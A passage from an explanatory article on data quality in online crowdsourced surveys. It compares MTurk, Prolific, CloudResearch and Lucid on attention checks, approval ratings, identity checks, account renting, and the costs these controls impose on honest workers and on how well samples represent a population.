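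MTurk has closed, and CloudResearch has been replacing its MTurk service with Connect, so these prices and percentages are historical. The newest large comparison, *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026), covers 13,053 people. According to the summary by Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Prolific and CloudResearch supplied better answers but less representative samples, Lucid supplied more representative samples but worse answers, and MTurk was poor on both counts.

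The nine-sample comparison also found that putting two attention checks early in a survey improved the answers without making the sample less representative. This simple remedy for carelessness may depend on using checks that workers haven't seen before. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, MTurk users did reasonably well on common attention checks, but most failed a less familiar test.

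### Ratings, identity checks and bought accounts

Approval ratings add little to these controls. In Peer and colleagues' comparison, a worker's rating did not predict answer quality. The median self-reported rating was 98% on both MTurk and Prolific, even when the researchers had set no minimum. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the expectation that academics will pay everyone who finishes a study.

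Identity checks make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. This matters because spot checks depend on linking a worker's tasks. Suppose someone fakes 20 of 100 tasks, and the requester checks a tenth of each account's work. If all the tasks come from one account, the requester will probably find a fake and can close the account. If the worker spreads the tasks evenly over ten accounts, the requester checks one task from each and on average catches only two accounts, so the worker can continue with the other eight.

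But the owner of a verified account can sell or rent it, as with the Outlier accounts, and the new user then works under a good rating that someone else earned. Repeating the identity check during the work would make renting less convenient, though an owner who shares the earnings could pass it again.

Identity checks also don't make anyone work harder. When Amazon tightened its checks in 2019, suspicious internet addresses became rarer on MTurk, but Ahler and colleagues found no drop in the overall share of untrustworthy responses.

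### What the controls cost honest people

Every cutoff strict enough to catch most fakers also rejects some honest workers, who lose pay and sometimes their accounts. Even a simple attention check can fail attentive people. Douglas and colleagues describe one that asked people whether all their friends were aliens. Some gave thoughtful replies, including that we would all be aliens if life existed elsewhere, and a researcher who accepts only "no" would count them as inattentive. Attention checks can also change how people experience a survey and so affect their other answers.

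Identity checks reduce workers' privacy, since workers may have to give a company they don't know their identity documents, location and device details to earn a couple of dollars. A requester who requires identification may also lose many of the more sincere people, as Pew found in its test of voter records.

The people who remain may also differ from the population the requester wants to study. Women made up 68% of Douglas and colleagues' Prolific sample and 36% of their MTurk sample, so moving from MTurk to Prolific, the better platform, would have changed the results for any question that men and women answer differently. Cohen and colleagues mention that Prolific's membership became distorted in July 2021, after a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended it as a way to make money. Researchers can set quotas to correct such imbalances, but in the nine-sample comparison,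 samples with quotas were more representative and often had worse answers. Quotas for hard-to-find groups can also attract fraudsters, as they did in YouGov's churchgoing survey.
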